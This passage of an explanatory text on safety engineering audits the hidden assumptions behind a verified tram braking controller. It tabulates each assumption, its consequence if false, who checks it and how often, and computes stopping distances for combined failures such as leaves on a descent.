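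An auditor can start with the formula and identify the assumptions behind each symbol. Li and colleagues found 14 kinds of assumption in published papers, including timing, sensing, starting conditions and human behaviour. The auditor can then use these as a checklist to find what is missing from the formula. The stopping distances below are for 10 metres per second.

| Assumption | If it is false | Who checks it, and how | When to check again |
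|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 1.25 m/s² | With leaves, 100 metres to stop instead of 40 | Brake engineers, with wet rails and a full tram, and a monitor in use | Every autumn, and after a change of brakes |
| The track is level | On a 4 percent descent, 58 metres instead of 40 | Route planners, from survey maps | When the route changes |
| The brakes act at once | A delay of 0.4 seconds adds 4 metres | Brake engineers, by timing command and response | After repairs |
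| The controller runs every 0.1 seconds | One missed cycle adds 1.8 metres | Programmers, from logs and with a timing alarm | At every software release |
| The measured distance is exact | An error of half a metre adds half a metre | Sensor engineers, with targets at known distances | Monthly |
| The radar sees every obstacle | The tram doesn't brake | Sensor engineers, with low, dark and partly hidden objects | After software updates and near misses |
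| Obstacles stand still and first appear far enough away | The theorem doesn't apply | Safety analysts, from STPA and records of emergency stops | Yearly, and when the street changes |
| The running program behaves like the model | Unknown | The proof team, by replaying logs | After a new compiler or processor |
| Nobody cancels the braking | The theorem doesn't apply | The operations manager, from logs and talks with staff | When procedures change |
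| Avoiding collisions is enough | Passengers may fall | The tram company, from injury reports and complaints | Yearly |

The assumption that the track is level is the best hidden of these. The model has no term for gravity, and no equation states that the track is level, so a core wouldn't list the assumption and a consistency check would find nothing wrong. Replaying logs from a hill or running the braking monitor would reveal it, but only after a tram had gone down a hill.

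The controller can allow for some of these errors. On a 4 percent descent, with a brake delay of 0.4 seconds and a distance error of half a metre, it has to start braking at about 65 metres instead of 42, assuming the tram holds its speed during the delay. The engineers can put these numbers into the formula and prove the theorem again.

They also have to consider failures in combination. Leaves alone add 60 metres to the stopping distance, and the descent alone adds 18. With both, the tram decelerates at only about 0.11 metres per second squared and needs roughly 460 metres to stop. Allowing that much braking distance is impractical, so the company has to limit the speed on hills in autumn or rely on the track brake. Dubray checked the repaired payment software with all five modelled failures switched on at once and found another defect in the repair.

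Krentsel and colleagues recommend that important assumptions be explicit, monitored and versioned. For the tram, each row of the table needs a date, a named person and the version of the software and brakes it refers to. If the company fits new brakes, it can then see which checks have expired.

The table can't have a row for a condition that nobody has thought to model or measure. Any example we can give, like the moon over Thule or the processor record that let information leak through seL4, is one that somebody has since thought of. For a tram, such a condition might once have been a coat caught in a closing door. The controller detects obstacles ahead of the tram, but the owner of the coat is beside it. The brakes, radar and computer would all be working as assumed, so no monitor would raise an alarm. The company would learn of the problem from a passenger who shouted or from an accident,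 and only then could it add the row.
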